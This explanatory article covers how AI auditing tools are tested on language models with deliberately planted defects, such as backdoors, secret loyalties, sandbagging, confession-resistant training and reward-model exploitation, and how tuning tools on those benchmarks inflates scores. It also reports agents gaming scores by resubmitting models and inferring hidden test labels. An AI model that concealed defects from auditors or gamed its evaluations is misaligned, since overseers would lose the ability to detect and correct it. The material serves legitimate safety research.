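# Tuning AI safety tools on the benchmarks used to validate them

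## How auditing tools are tested on models with planted defects

An auditing tool is any method, human or automated, for finding unwanted behaviour in a trained AI model, usually a large language model like those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The behaviour can be as mild as constant flattery or as serious as a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools also use its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output). Interpretability methods are white-box tools that read or change these internal computations to explain the model's behaviour.

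Real defects are poor material for testing auditing tools because very few come with a known right answer. Researchers therefore train models to have a defect they choose and check whether a tool finds it. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. A defect benchmark is a fixed collection of model organisms with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let developers compare and improve tools, but a developer who keeps adjusting a tool against the same planted defects can raise its score without making it any better at finding new ones. Inflation is the amount by which the benchmark score exceeds the tool's success on new defects of the kind it is claimed to find.

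### Why researchers plant defects

Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in 2025. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published that July, Anthropic's researchers asked how they could rule out serious problems that such an audit had missed. The audit alone cannot answer this, because finding nothing is as consistent with a weak tool as with a sound model.

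The case for planting defects was made earlier, in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an August 2023 research proposal from Anthropic. It argued that a model which is very good at deceiving people will also evade the methods meant to detect deception, so researchers can't collect naturally deceptive models to practise on. It suggested starting with models deliberately built to be deceptive, and using them both to find out which detection methods work and to improve the ones that don't. Using the same models for both purposes risks inflating the methods' test results.

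The proposal also ranked demonstrations by realism. In the least realistic, a model shows the bad behaviour because researchers explicitly trained or prompted it to. In the most realistic, the behaviour emerges even though the developers designed the training to discourage it. Most model organisms in current benchmarks are near the less realistic end. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, describe them as simplified proxies for behaviours that emerge naturally. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, point out that generalising from such proxies assumes they resemble deployed models closely enough. After training the same defects into small models in seven ways, Szablewski and colleagues had substantial doubt that current organisms do.

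### Two recipes for planting a defect

Both common methods of planting a defect fine-tune a finished language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used both methods in *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 model organisms, and give the quantities.

In transcript distillation, the training texts are example conversations. AuditBench instructed a version of Claude to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with some defect, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and steered it into conversations that brought out the defect. It then fine-tuned the target model on 3,000 of these conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, which keep the model's behaviour normal on most other inputs.

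Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on texts that describe the behaviour. For each defect, the team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which testers had observed PRISM-4 behaving that way. After this training, the model shows the defect when its instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

Models trained only with these recipes often admit to the defect when asked, which would make the audit trivial. The AuditBench team therefore added training against confession, which they call adversarial training. An automated interrogator extracts confessions from a model playing PRISM-4, a second language model rewrites those replies to remove the admission, and the organism trains on the rewritten replies.

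Researchers can also combine methods of planting a defect. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a model whose hidden aim is to get high scores from the reward model, which grades replies automatically during training. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of such graders, including a preference for needless decimal places (in one sample conversation, the finished model says that July has 31.0 days). They then trained it on pairs of replies to prefer the one that exploited more of the biases, and finally trained it not to confess.

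### The tools

Seven tools come up again and again in this literature.

- Prompting is ordinary conversation. The auditor asks the model about itself, or sets up situations in which a defect ought to show.
- Forcing the start of a reply, also called prefilling, means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, used openings such as "My secret is:" on three families of secret-keeping models, and on two of the three this revealed the secret more than 90% of the time.
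- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The auditor looks at which features are active and what they stand for.
- The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer of the model and applies the model's own final step to them, the one that turns activations into probabilities for the next word. A word that the model suppresses in its actual output can appear here.
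- Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations while the model is writing. One common vector is the difference between the activations for an honest and a dishonest reply.
- An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, warn that theirs often gives an answer even when its confidence is low.
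- A linear probe is a simple statistical classifier that predicts a label from activations. To build one for deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) pairs the same factual statement with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest, and fits a logistic regression that tells the two cases apart. The method leaves out the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of each statement, so that the probe cannot go by whether the statement is true.

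Except for the probe, which returns a number, these tools produce material that a person or an investigator agent has to interpret. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), for example, report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that one human working with an automated agent identified three deliberately trained saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. An investigator agent is a language model that audits another model with whatever tools it has and then names the defect it suspects. Anthropic moved to agents partly for repeatability, because an agent starts every run from the same state, whereas a person who has played an auditing game once knows the answer. But the developer who edits the agent's instructions between runs also remembers the answer, and automation lets that developer edit and rerun the audit far more often than would be possible with human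 auditors.

### Why raw tools need tuning

If tuning were forbidden, benchmark scores would be misleadingly low, because a raw tool is often close to useless. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found raw white-box output too long and noisy for an investigator agent to use directly. Their sparse-autoencoder tool starts from the 50 most active features at every token of 50 prompts. To reduce this output, they had a language model discard features that concern only syntax, then score how coherent the remaining features were at each position, and they dropped every position below a threshold. They tried eleven thresholds and chose 0.4, because lower values let in noise and higher ones removed too much. They tried fifteen cut-offs for the logit lens. They also tried nine strengths for each of two kinds of steering vector, because stronger steering reveals more but garbles the text. In total they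 tried 44 settings, not counting prompts, layers, or the other steering vectors they tested and abandoned.

The engineering helped black-box tools most clearly. Prefilling and two related techniques alone left the agent's success rate at about 35%, no better than ordinary chat. When the team wrapped the same techniques in software that generates varied inputs and runs them in bulk, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%. Part of that gain could be inflation from tuning on the benchmark, but probably not most of it. One of the improved tools has the model write the user's side of the conversation. In 29 of 32 runs, it exposed a defect that was absent from the team's development models, constant praise for Anthropic's own researchers. The agent rarely found this defect with chat alone.

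### The development cycle

An invented example shows how a team can tune a tool on the benchmark used to validate it. A small team has a sparse-autoencoder tool and five model organisms, each with a different defect. The team gives the tool to an investigator agent, runs the agent 20 times on each organism, and counts the runs in which it names the right defect. The first version succeeds in 40 of the 100 runs. A version with a stricter noise filter succeeds in 46, so the team keeps the filter. Rewording the feature labels gives 43 successes, so the team discards the new wording. Reading activations from a deeper layer gives 51. After 25 variants, the best has succeeded in 58 runs, and the team publishes a success rate of 58%.

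Another group then supplies five organisms whose defects nobody on the team has seen. The final version succeeds in 44 runs out of 100, and the first version succeeds in 39 on the same five. Tuning therefore improved the result by 5 points, compared with 18 on the benchmark. The published figure of 58 is 14 points higher than the 44 achieved on the unseen defects.

The development set consists of the team's original five organisms and anything else that influenced a decision, including an organism that someone opened only to fix a bug, or one whose odd result led to a change in the scoring rule. The held-out set consists of defects that played no part in any decision, and the team runs the finished tool on them once. If a disappointing result leads the team to adjust the filter, those defects become part of the development set and the next test needs new ones.

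Published work does not always use separate models to develop and test an auditing tool. Anthropic developed and tested its investigator agent on the same auditing game. A single run of the agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and a version that pools the findings of many parallel runs found it 42% of the time. The researchers took precautions against overfitting, which means adjusting a method so closely to particular cases that its success does not carry over to others. They still call the overlap a form of contamination and warn that the results may be unrepresentative. Pooling many runs should help on other models too, but one game is weak evidence of how much.

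Cywiński and colleagues were more careful. They tuned their settings on a validation set and tested on separate prompts. Karvonen and colleagues followed the same method when they wrote two questions for their oracle in each setting and reported the better one. This guards against overfitting to particular wordings, but it cannot show how the tools would do on a fourth kind of secret, because the validation and test sets use the same three families of secret-keeping models.

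### Four ways a published score can mislead

Four separate faults can hide behind a figure like the invented 58%, and a sound test deals with them in turn.

If a team tests 25 variants of an auditing tool and picks the one that scores best, that variant probably owes part of its lead to luck. Over 100 runs, two equally good variants can easily differ by several points by chance. The likely size of this effect depends on how many variants the team tried and how many runs each score is based on, so a tester who knows those numbers can estimate it.

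A benchmark may also contain too few types of defect. A filter that works well on flattery and secret loyalty might discard the features needed to detect deliberate underperformance. Testing on more prompts, or on more models with the same defects, would not reveal this, so testers have to hold out whole types of defect from tuning. The same applies to trained detectors such as linear probes, which may have learned to detect only one kind of deception.

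Planting a defect by fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of texts can leave traces that a naturally arising defect would not, and a tool can score well by detecting those traces. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their model families without any unrelated conversation. This biased the models' activations so strongly towards the secret that white-box tools became unrealistically effective on one of the two families. They retrained both with ten times as much unrelated chat as secret-related material. Testers need control models to tell whether a tool has found the defect or only the traces of planting it.

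The last fault is that the people who plant defects for a benchmark are usually not trying to beat one particular tool, whereas a real defect may come from someone who has studied the tool, or from a training process that penalises whatever the tool detects. Concealment can spread even to techniques that the training did not target. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained an organism not to confess its hidden aim. Before that training, two techniques that avoid the assistant's usual role had exposed the aim, one by having the model write the user's next message and the other by having it continue a third-person description of the assistant. Afterwards neither did, although the training had not included them. Keeping the test defects secret stops developers from tuning the tool to them, but to learn how the tool fares against an opponent, the tester has to give the finished tool to someone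 who knows how it works and let that person build defects to defeat it.

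## Estimating how much repeated testing raises a score

Luck is the one source of inflation that a tester can estimate with arithmetic, before looking at the tool at all. Suppose a tool has a true hit rate $p$, meaning that it would find that fraction of all the defects its developers want to make claims about. A team that tests it once on each of $n$ defects will measure a rate that scatters around $p$ with a standard error of

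$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Now let the team test $k$ variants that are all equally good, and report the best. Each score is $p$ plus an error of that size, and the errors roughly follow a bell curve, so the reported score will on average be

$$p + m_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its value is 1.87 for 20 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. It grows slowly because each new draw has to beat all the earlier ones.

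AuditBench covers 14 behaviours. If every variant finds half of all such defects, the standard error is 13 points, and the best of 20 independent variants will score about 75% by the bell-curve approximation, or 74% by exact calculation. So a team can report a variant that found ten or eleven of the 14 defects even though each of its 20 variants finds seven on average.

Real variants are not independent, because most share nearly all their code and tend to succeed and fail on the same defects. We can allow for this by splitting each variant's error into a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score up or down together, so picking the best variant gains nothing from it. If the scores correlate at $\rho$, only a fraction $1-\rho$ of the variance belongs to the individual variant, and the expected gain is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation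 of 0.8, that factor is 0.45, so the best of 20 variants scores about 61% and the best of 1,000 about 69%.

At a hit rate of 50%, a correlation of 0.8 means any two variants get the same result on nine defects in ten, so they typically differ on one or two defects out of 14. Two settings of a noise filter could well be that similar, while a sparse autoencoder and a prompting tool are probably much less similar. A team that keeps the result of every variant on every defect can measure the correlation instead of guessing it, so testers should ask for those records as well as the number of variants.

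The table gives the average best score when every variant has a true hit rate of 50%. The last column is for a test set of 50,000 images, the size of the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers.

| Variants tried | 14 defects, independent scores | 14 defects, correlation 0.8 | 50,000 images, independent scores |
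|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 66% | 57% | 50.3% |
| 20 | 75% | 61% | 50.4% |
| 100 | 84% | 65% | 50.6% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 69% | 50.7% |

These figures show how much a score would rise if tuning had no effect. Most tuning has some effect, and a variant that is much better than the others needs less luck to get the highest score. But if a team tries 20 similar variants on 14 defects and reports a rise from 50% to 61%, luck alone would produce a rise that large.

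When the variants' scores are correlated, picking the best one inflates the score less, but the score is no more accurate overall. If the 14 defects happen to suit the whole family of variants, every score is too high. At a correlation of 0.8, this shared error has a standard deviation of about 12 points. The reported 61% is 11 points too high on average, and could easily be off by another 12 in either direction.

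### Reruns and extra models

The obvious remedy is to collect more results. AuditBench has four models per behaviour, which gives 56 results instead of 14, and with 56 independent defects the standard error would fall from 13 points to 7. But four models with the same defect are not four defects. A tool that recognises flattery in one of them will probably recognise it in the others. Pollsters have the same problem when they interview four people from each household, and they correct for it by calculating an effective sample size:

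$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of models per defect and $r$ is the correlation between a tool's results on two models with the same defect. The 56 results are equivalent to about 16 independent ones if $r$ is 0.8, and 22 if $r$ is 0.5. Adding more models per defect cannot raise the effective number above $n/r$, which is 17.5 when $r$ is 0.8 and 28 when $r$ is 0.5.

The true value of $r$ is probably well below 1, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that audit success varies greatly with the training recipe. The extra models therefore add some information, especially about which recipes a tool works on.

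Rerunning the audit also helps, by reducing the effect of luck on each score. The hypothetical team in the previous section ran each variant 20 times on each of five organisms. With those 100 runs, each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so picking the best of 25 equally good variants would raise the reported score by up to 10 points through luck alone. Ten times as many runs would cut this to about 3 points, which may well justify the extra runs.

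More runs would not make up for having only five defects. Suppose the tool's true hit rate is 90% on two of the five and 10% on the other three. Unlimited reruns would show that its average on these five is exactly 42%, but as an estimate for new defects of the same sort, that average would still have a standard error of about 20 points.

### When each try depends on earlier scores

So far the calculation has assumed that the team could have listed the $k$ variants in advance, but developers look at the last score before deciding what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the usual guarantees for held-out data assume that whatever the team is testing does not depend on those data. Choosing variants in response to scores violates that assumption. They cite a classic simulation in which Freedman picked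 out the variables that seemed to predict an outcome, fitted a regression to them on the same data, and found significant relationships where none existed.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how quickly repeated testing can inflate a score. The organiser of a competition hides a list of yes-or-no labels and tells contestants only their scores. An attacker submits random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept guess agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

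Blum and Hardt used 4,000 hidden labels. With that many labels and 1,000 random guesses, the best single guess would score about 52.6% by the formula above, and a similar calculation puts the majority vote at about 61%. Both would score 50% on fresh labels. In general, the error from picking the best of a fixed list grows like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, while under adaptive reuse it can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

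Ordinary tuning of an auditing tool somewhat resembles random guessing, even though nobody chooses the changes at random. The invented team kept its stricter filter and then its deeper layer because each scored better on the benchmark. Any luck that contributed to those two gains accumulated in the finished tool's score.

Dwork and colleagues and Blum and Hardt each propose a way to reuse held-out data safely, and both methods work by limiting what the developer learns. Dwork and colleagues call their version of the reusable holdout Thresholdout. The developer can do anything with the development data but reaches the held-out data only through an algorithm, which treats each submission as follows:

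1. It computes the submission's score on the development data and on the held-out data.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with a threshold, adding random noise to the comparison.
3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, it returns the development score, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above it, the algorithm returns the held-out score with fresh noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
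5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise limits how much any single held-out case affects the answers, so the developer cannot gradually work out what the cases are. The number of submissions that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the developer does not overfit too often.

The Ladder is a simpler method, in which the organiser keeps a record of the best score so far. When a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, and the contestant learns nothing about how close the attempt came. A second version needs no preset margin. The improvement must instead exceed the standard error of the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt adapted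 their attack to do this version the most harm, but the scores stayed within the range expected from chance.

Neither method helps much with only 14 defects. Thresholdout's noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of a single case, and one defect in 14 is worth 7 points, so the noise would also hide most of the improvements a developer hopes to see. The Ladder's second version would count a variant as an improvement if it found two more defects than the previous best and lost none, but not if it found only one more. This is a weak filter, because when two equally good variants differ on two defects, the new one will find both a quarter of the time by chance. Blum and Hardt's theorem for the fixed-margin version gives no useful limit on the error with so few defects.

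A formula from Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, can be used to estimate how much data such guarantees need. Their Ladder returns one bit per submission, indicating whether it beat the best so far, and they allow 50 submissions and at most seven improvements. With 5,000 test cases, the formula puts the first recorded model's true score within 2.4 points of its measured score and the seventh's within 4.7 points, with 95% confidence that all seven margins hold together. With 14 cases, the margins are 45 points for the first and 89 for the seventh. To reduce the first margin to 10 points, a tester would need about 280 independent defects.

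### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

Evidence indicates that years of adaptive reuse have not made the best-known machine learning benchmarks useless, as they would have if reuse did as much harm in practice as it can in theory.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) closely followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, then retested existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell significantly, but the classifiers' ranking barely changed. Each point gained on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one, whereas one would expect smaller gains on the new set if years of tuning had fitted the classifiers to the old images. Recht and colleagues attribute the fall to slightly harder images in the new sets.

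*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants submit predictions repeatedly and see a public ranking. A separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. A comparison of the public and final results showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

One explanation is that successive models are very similar. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. This is the correlation effect described at the start of this section, and 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6.

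Moritz Hardt co-authored all the studies in this literature described so far except the ImageNet replication and the 2026 paper, and he has contributed other explanations too. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who use held-out data only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. Zrnic and Hardt proved better guarantees for analysts whose choices depend mainly on recent results, in work that Bertran and colleagues summarise.

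Similarity between variants should also protect auditing tools, but not enough. If 20 variants of an auditing tool each had a true hit rate of 50% and were as alike as those ImageNet classifiers, the best would still score about 66% on 14 defects. Most of ImageNet's robustness comes from its size. Mania and colleagues calculate that 50,000 images are enough to measure more than 250,000 classifiers to within one point each, even ignoring their similarity, provided that the list of classifiers is fixed in advance. By contrast, one auditing tool that finds seven of 14 defects has a 95% confidence interval from 23% to 77%.

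The comparison with ImageNet is also weaker than it first appears, because the classifiers kept their ranking in the replication but not their accuracy figures, even though the new images were carefully collected to match the originals. A ranking can be enough for choosing between two classifiers, but someone deciding whether to trust an audit needs to know how many defects the tool will miss. A ranking based on 14 cases can't be expected to be stable either. Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry in a Kaggle photo-quality competition with each of the next nine on 8,400 fresh examples, and only two of the nine differed from it significantly.

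Both replications also drew their new cases from the same source as the old ones. A safety tool has to work on defects that nobody has planted yet, including types missing from the benchmark. Evidence that reuse did little harm on similar images has no bearing on whether a tool will work on those defects.

Finally, Kaggle contestants learn little more than a score, while the developer of an auditing tool usually knows what each planted defect is and can read the transcripts to see why the tool missed it. Experiments with AI agents suggest that this extra access can matter a lot.

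### AI agents that tune methods automatically

AI agents can now run the whole tuning cycle of proposing a change, testing it and choosing the next one, which makes $k$ very large. Experimenters can also measure the inflation directly by withholding information from an agent and then scoring its final method on data it never saw.

Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, including images, text and census records. When the agents saw only validation scores, those scores stayed close to the scores on hidden data, sometimes over hundreds of iterations. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. For some tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels to it. The validation result was more than 10% better than the hidden one at 38 of 102 recorded checkpoints.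 The smallest validation set in the main experiment had 5,000 examples, so the close match there is weak evidence about a benchmark of 14 defects. The researchers deliberately provoked the later gaps, but these do show that much depends on whether the developer sees the cases or only the score.

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a less obvious leak of the same kind. In the first of its two studies, on recordings of Quran recitation, the failure report shown to the agents included the expected answers. For the second study, the experimenters removed those answers, split the recordings into 151 for tuning and 107 for the final test, and did the final scoring themselves.

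Bertran and colleagues also found a way to detect overfitting. They had one agent summarise the winning strategy in at most 128 tokens, then gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation data. If the new agent could not match the original validation result, the original had usually overfitted. The check caught all 38 overfitted checkpoints and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. A tester could try the same check on an auditing tool by having someone who has never seen the benchmark rebuild the tool from a short description.

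Agents can also extract hidden information from scores alone. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine Claude agents worked on how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A result of 0 means no improvement over the weak model, and 1 means matching a strong model trained on the correct labels. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days by tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, with unlimited calls to the program that scored their predictions on the test set. Some agents trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

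Wen and colleagues concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set, so the 0.97 needs support from fresh data. The best method provides some support, since it also worked on mathematics and coding datasets after the researchers adjusted its settings. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When they tried one of the top methods on a production-scale model, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect their implementation was partly responsible for the small gain.

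Other studies report gaps of various sizes between tuned and fresh results:

- *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions for agents. If the experimenters had picked each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score, the share of entries winning medals would have been 9 to 13 points higher. Part of that difference is itself luck, because picking by test score selects the entries that happened to do well on the test.
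- *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that GEPA, a program that automatically optimises agents, made strong gains on the tasks it was tuned on. On a second set of tasks the benefit was weak or negative.
- *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent searching for a formula to fit some data. Within eight minutes it had one that explained 96% of the variance in the development data and 59% in hidden data from outside the range it had seen. Further tuning on the development data then led the agent away from the formula that did best on the hidden data.

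The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. Their system rewrote a research agent's code 99 times, keeping a rewrite only if it raised the agent's average score on data hidden from that agent. The seven rewrites it kept raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. Selecting rewrites by this score could have inflated it, but the improvement carried over to four benchmarks not used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the tuning set. On all four, the final agent matched or beat one that people had developed over two years.

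Even there, the later rounds of selection helped less than the score suggests. The version from step 47 beat the final version, from step 85, on two of the four outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues had chosen varied tuning tasks from three fields to favour general improvements over tricks that work on one task. This variety probably explains much of why the gains carried over.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) directly tested the value of using a variety of benchmarks. Their agents looked for ways to train unwanted behaviours such as deception and sycophancy out of small language models. For each of ten behaviours, the agents tuned their methods on three to five benchmarks at once. In all ten cases, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

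Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their winning scores are too high, since each is the best of about 150 noisy results. Some agents understood this, and one reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The researchers caught 39 attempts at cheating among 1,601 methods, and in 26 of them the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.

They also checked whether a higher rank on the tuned benchmarks meant better behaviour in a separate automated audit, in which another AI model tries to provoke the unwanted behaviour in conversation. For deception, where lower scores are safer, one of the worst methods scored 8.1, a middling one 5.4 and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the middling method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. They audited only four methods per behaviour, so the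 pattern is tentative, but in both cases nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the ranking.

The result was very different when a team of agents was scored on only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The team found a method that closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues then ran three larger teams on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Each team tuned on a different benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on those benchmarks, respectively. On benchmarks the teams had not seen, the winning methods made almost no difference on average. Luck in picking the best score could hardly produce a gain as large as 70% of the gap.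 The gains were real but specific to the benchmark each method was tuned on, and correcting for the number of tries would not have revealed that.

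## Choosing which defects to hold out

A tool's real gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another, and the only way to find out is to test it on something new. The tester has to decide how different the new test should be, because each choice supports a different claim. Suppose a team has tuned an auditing tool on a model that flatters its users. The team could try new prompts on the same model, or move to a model that flatters in some other way, has a different bad habit, was trained to flatter on a different kind of text, or was built from a different base model. It could also test the tool on another kind of defect entirely, such as deliberate underperformance.

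| What is new in the test | What a good result supports | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The score does not depend on particular wordings | Almost nothing |
| Instances of a known behaviour | The tool finds this behaviour in other forms | New training texts and a training run for each instance |
| Behaviours | The tool finds behaviours its developers did not tune on, if they are similar in kind | The same, and fewer behaviours left for tuning |
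| Training recipes | The score does not depend on how researchers planted the defect | A second training pipeline and another model for each behaviour |
| Base models | The tool works on models other than the one it grew up on | Retraining every model organism and often rebuilding white-box tools |
| Types of defect | The tool finds kinds of defect that the development set lacked | New organisms, often a new way of scoring, and a narrower development set |

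Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at another. A tool may find new behaviours planted by a familiar recipe but miss a familiar behaviour planted by a new recipe. The tester should therefore hold out whatever is claimed not to affect the tool's performance. For example, if the claim is that the tool works however a behaviour was planted, the tester should hold out some of the recipes.

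Even at the simplest level, test material can be held out from the models but not from the tools. AuditBench calls 50 of its prompts held-out because the model organisms did not see them during training against confession. But its sparse-autoencoder, logit-lens and activation-oracle tools all read activations from those same prompts.

A new instance of a known behaviour can be harder to find than it sounds. AuditBench's secretly loyal model favours Russia's interests across policy discussions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to encourage extreme harmful actions in favour of one politician, but only under narrow conditions. As the title indicates, these models were hard to catch with black-box audits. Both are secret loyalties, but a tool's success at finding the broad kind is poor evidence that it can find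 the narrow kind.

How much work a new base model takes depends on the tool. The training texts can be reused. Sheshadri and colleagues used theirs to plant the same 14 behaviours in the smaller Qwen 3 14B, and *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reuses four of their document collections to build its own model organisms. For a black-box tool, most of the work is therefore already done. A sparse autoencoder fits only one base model, so each new model needs its own, and the best layer and filter settings may change too. AuditBench's main comparison of tools uses only Llama 3.3 70B, so it doesn't show how any of them would do on other base models.

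An auditing tool may not apply to a new type of defect. In AuditBench, an auditor has to describe something odd that a model does. A model that underperforms on purpose may do nothing odd, and the auditor has to work out how well it could have performed. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that prompting did not reliably bring out such a model's full ability. Further training on a single correct demonstration did, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so using it to detect deliberate underperformance risks false alarms.

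A held-out test can differ from the training set in several ways at once. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of extra weights that make a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. The researchers trained the main version on six categories of behaviour, then tested it on four families of models from earlier work. These families differed from the training set in both behaviour and training method, and some had also been trained not to confess. On one family, AuditBench, the adapter beat every white-box and black-box tool. This is good evidence, because success on a test with three differences is hard to explain by fitting to any one of them. If the adapter had failed, nobody could have told which difference was responsible. The reported version also left two categories out of its training, one of them deliberate underperformance, and a tester should ask why. If the researchers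 made that choice after seeing results on the outside families, those families belong to the development set.

### AuditBench's 56 models

AuditBench is the best worked example of these choices, since it varies behaviour and training separately and gives results for both. Its 14 behaviours fall roughly into three types, although the paper does not group them this way:

- Five please or court the user. The model flatters, defers to users who are wrong, encourages emotional attachment, grows drastically peppier as a conversation goes on, or gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.
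- Five slant its advice. It favours Russia's geopolitical interests, is sceptical of specific AI regulation, withholds information from users who might harm animals, defends the dignity of inanimate objects, or promotes itself when it summarises information.
- Four spoil its work. It writes programs that merely reproduce the expected test answers, builds reward functions that another model could cheat, invents citations on AI safety, or hides coded messages about AI welfare in text that it believes will serve as synthetic data.

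The team planted each behaviour using both recipes described earlier, transcript distillation and synthetic documents. It then trained two versions of each resulting model not to confess, one with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and one with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). SFT uses only the rewritten replies, while KTO also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confess less. Fourteen behaviours, two recipes and two training methods make 56 models.

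The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and then narrows its list of possible behaviours to ten guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leniently counts the audit as a success if any of the ten captures the planted behaviour. The 13 configurations are a default agent that can only chat and 12 others that each add a tool. Each configuration is run 16 times on every target model, for 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 in all.

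The results below are from the latest version of the paper. The team had found a fault in its KTO training data, so it retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The new figures replace the ones in Sheshadri and colleagues' blog post of March 2026.

### The 12 models used for tuning

Full audits take too much work to repeat for every design decision, so Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for development and judged tools on them with two less demanding checks. In one, a language model reads all of a tool's output at once and makes ten guesses at the defect. In the other, it judges separately whether each piece of output would point an auditor who didn't know the defect toward it.

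Results on the second check determined the settings chosen in the sweeps mentioned earlier, including a strength of 0.75 for the honesty steering vector and 1.25 for the vector derived from prefilled confessions. For the logit lens, the chosen setting keeps only positions where the middle-layer and final predictions differ by more than 12 in KL divergence.

The six behaviours in the development set are deference, animal welfare, inanimate objects, loyalty to Russia, AI regulation and invented citations. The set includes both recipes but only the SFT kind of training against confession. The benchmark therefore has four parts, depending on whether the development set includes the behaviour and whether it includes the kind of training against confession.

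| | SFT | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Six behaviours used for tuning | 12 models: the development set | 12 models: only the training against confession is new |
| Eight other behaviours | 16 models: only the behaviour is new | 16 models: both are new |

Under the grouping above, the development set includes all three types, and four of its six behaviours are slanted advice. The eight untouched behaviours can therefore test whether a tool works on new behaviours, but not whether it works on a new type.

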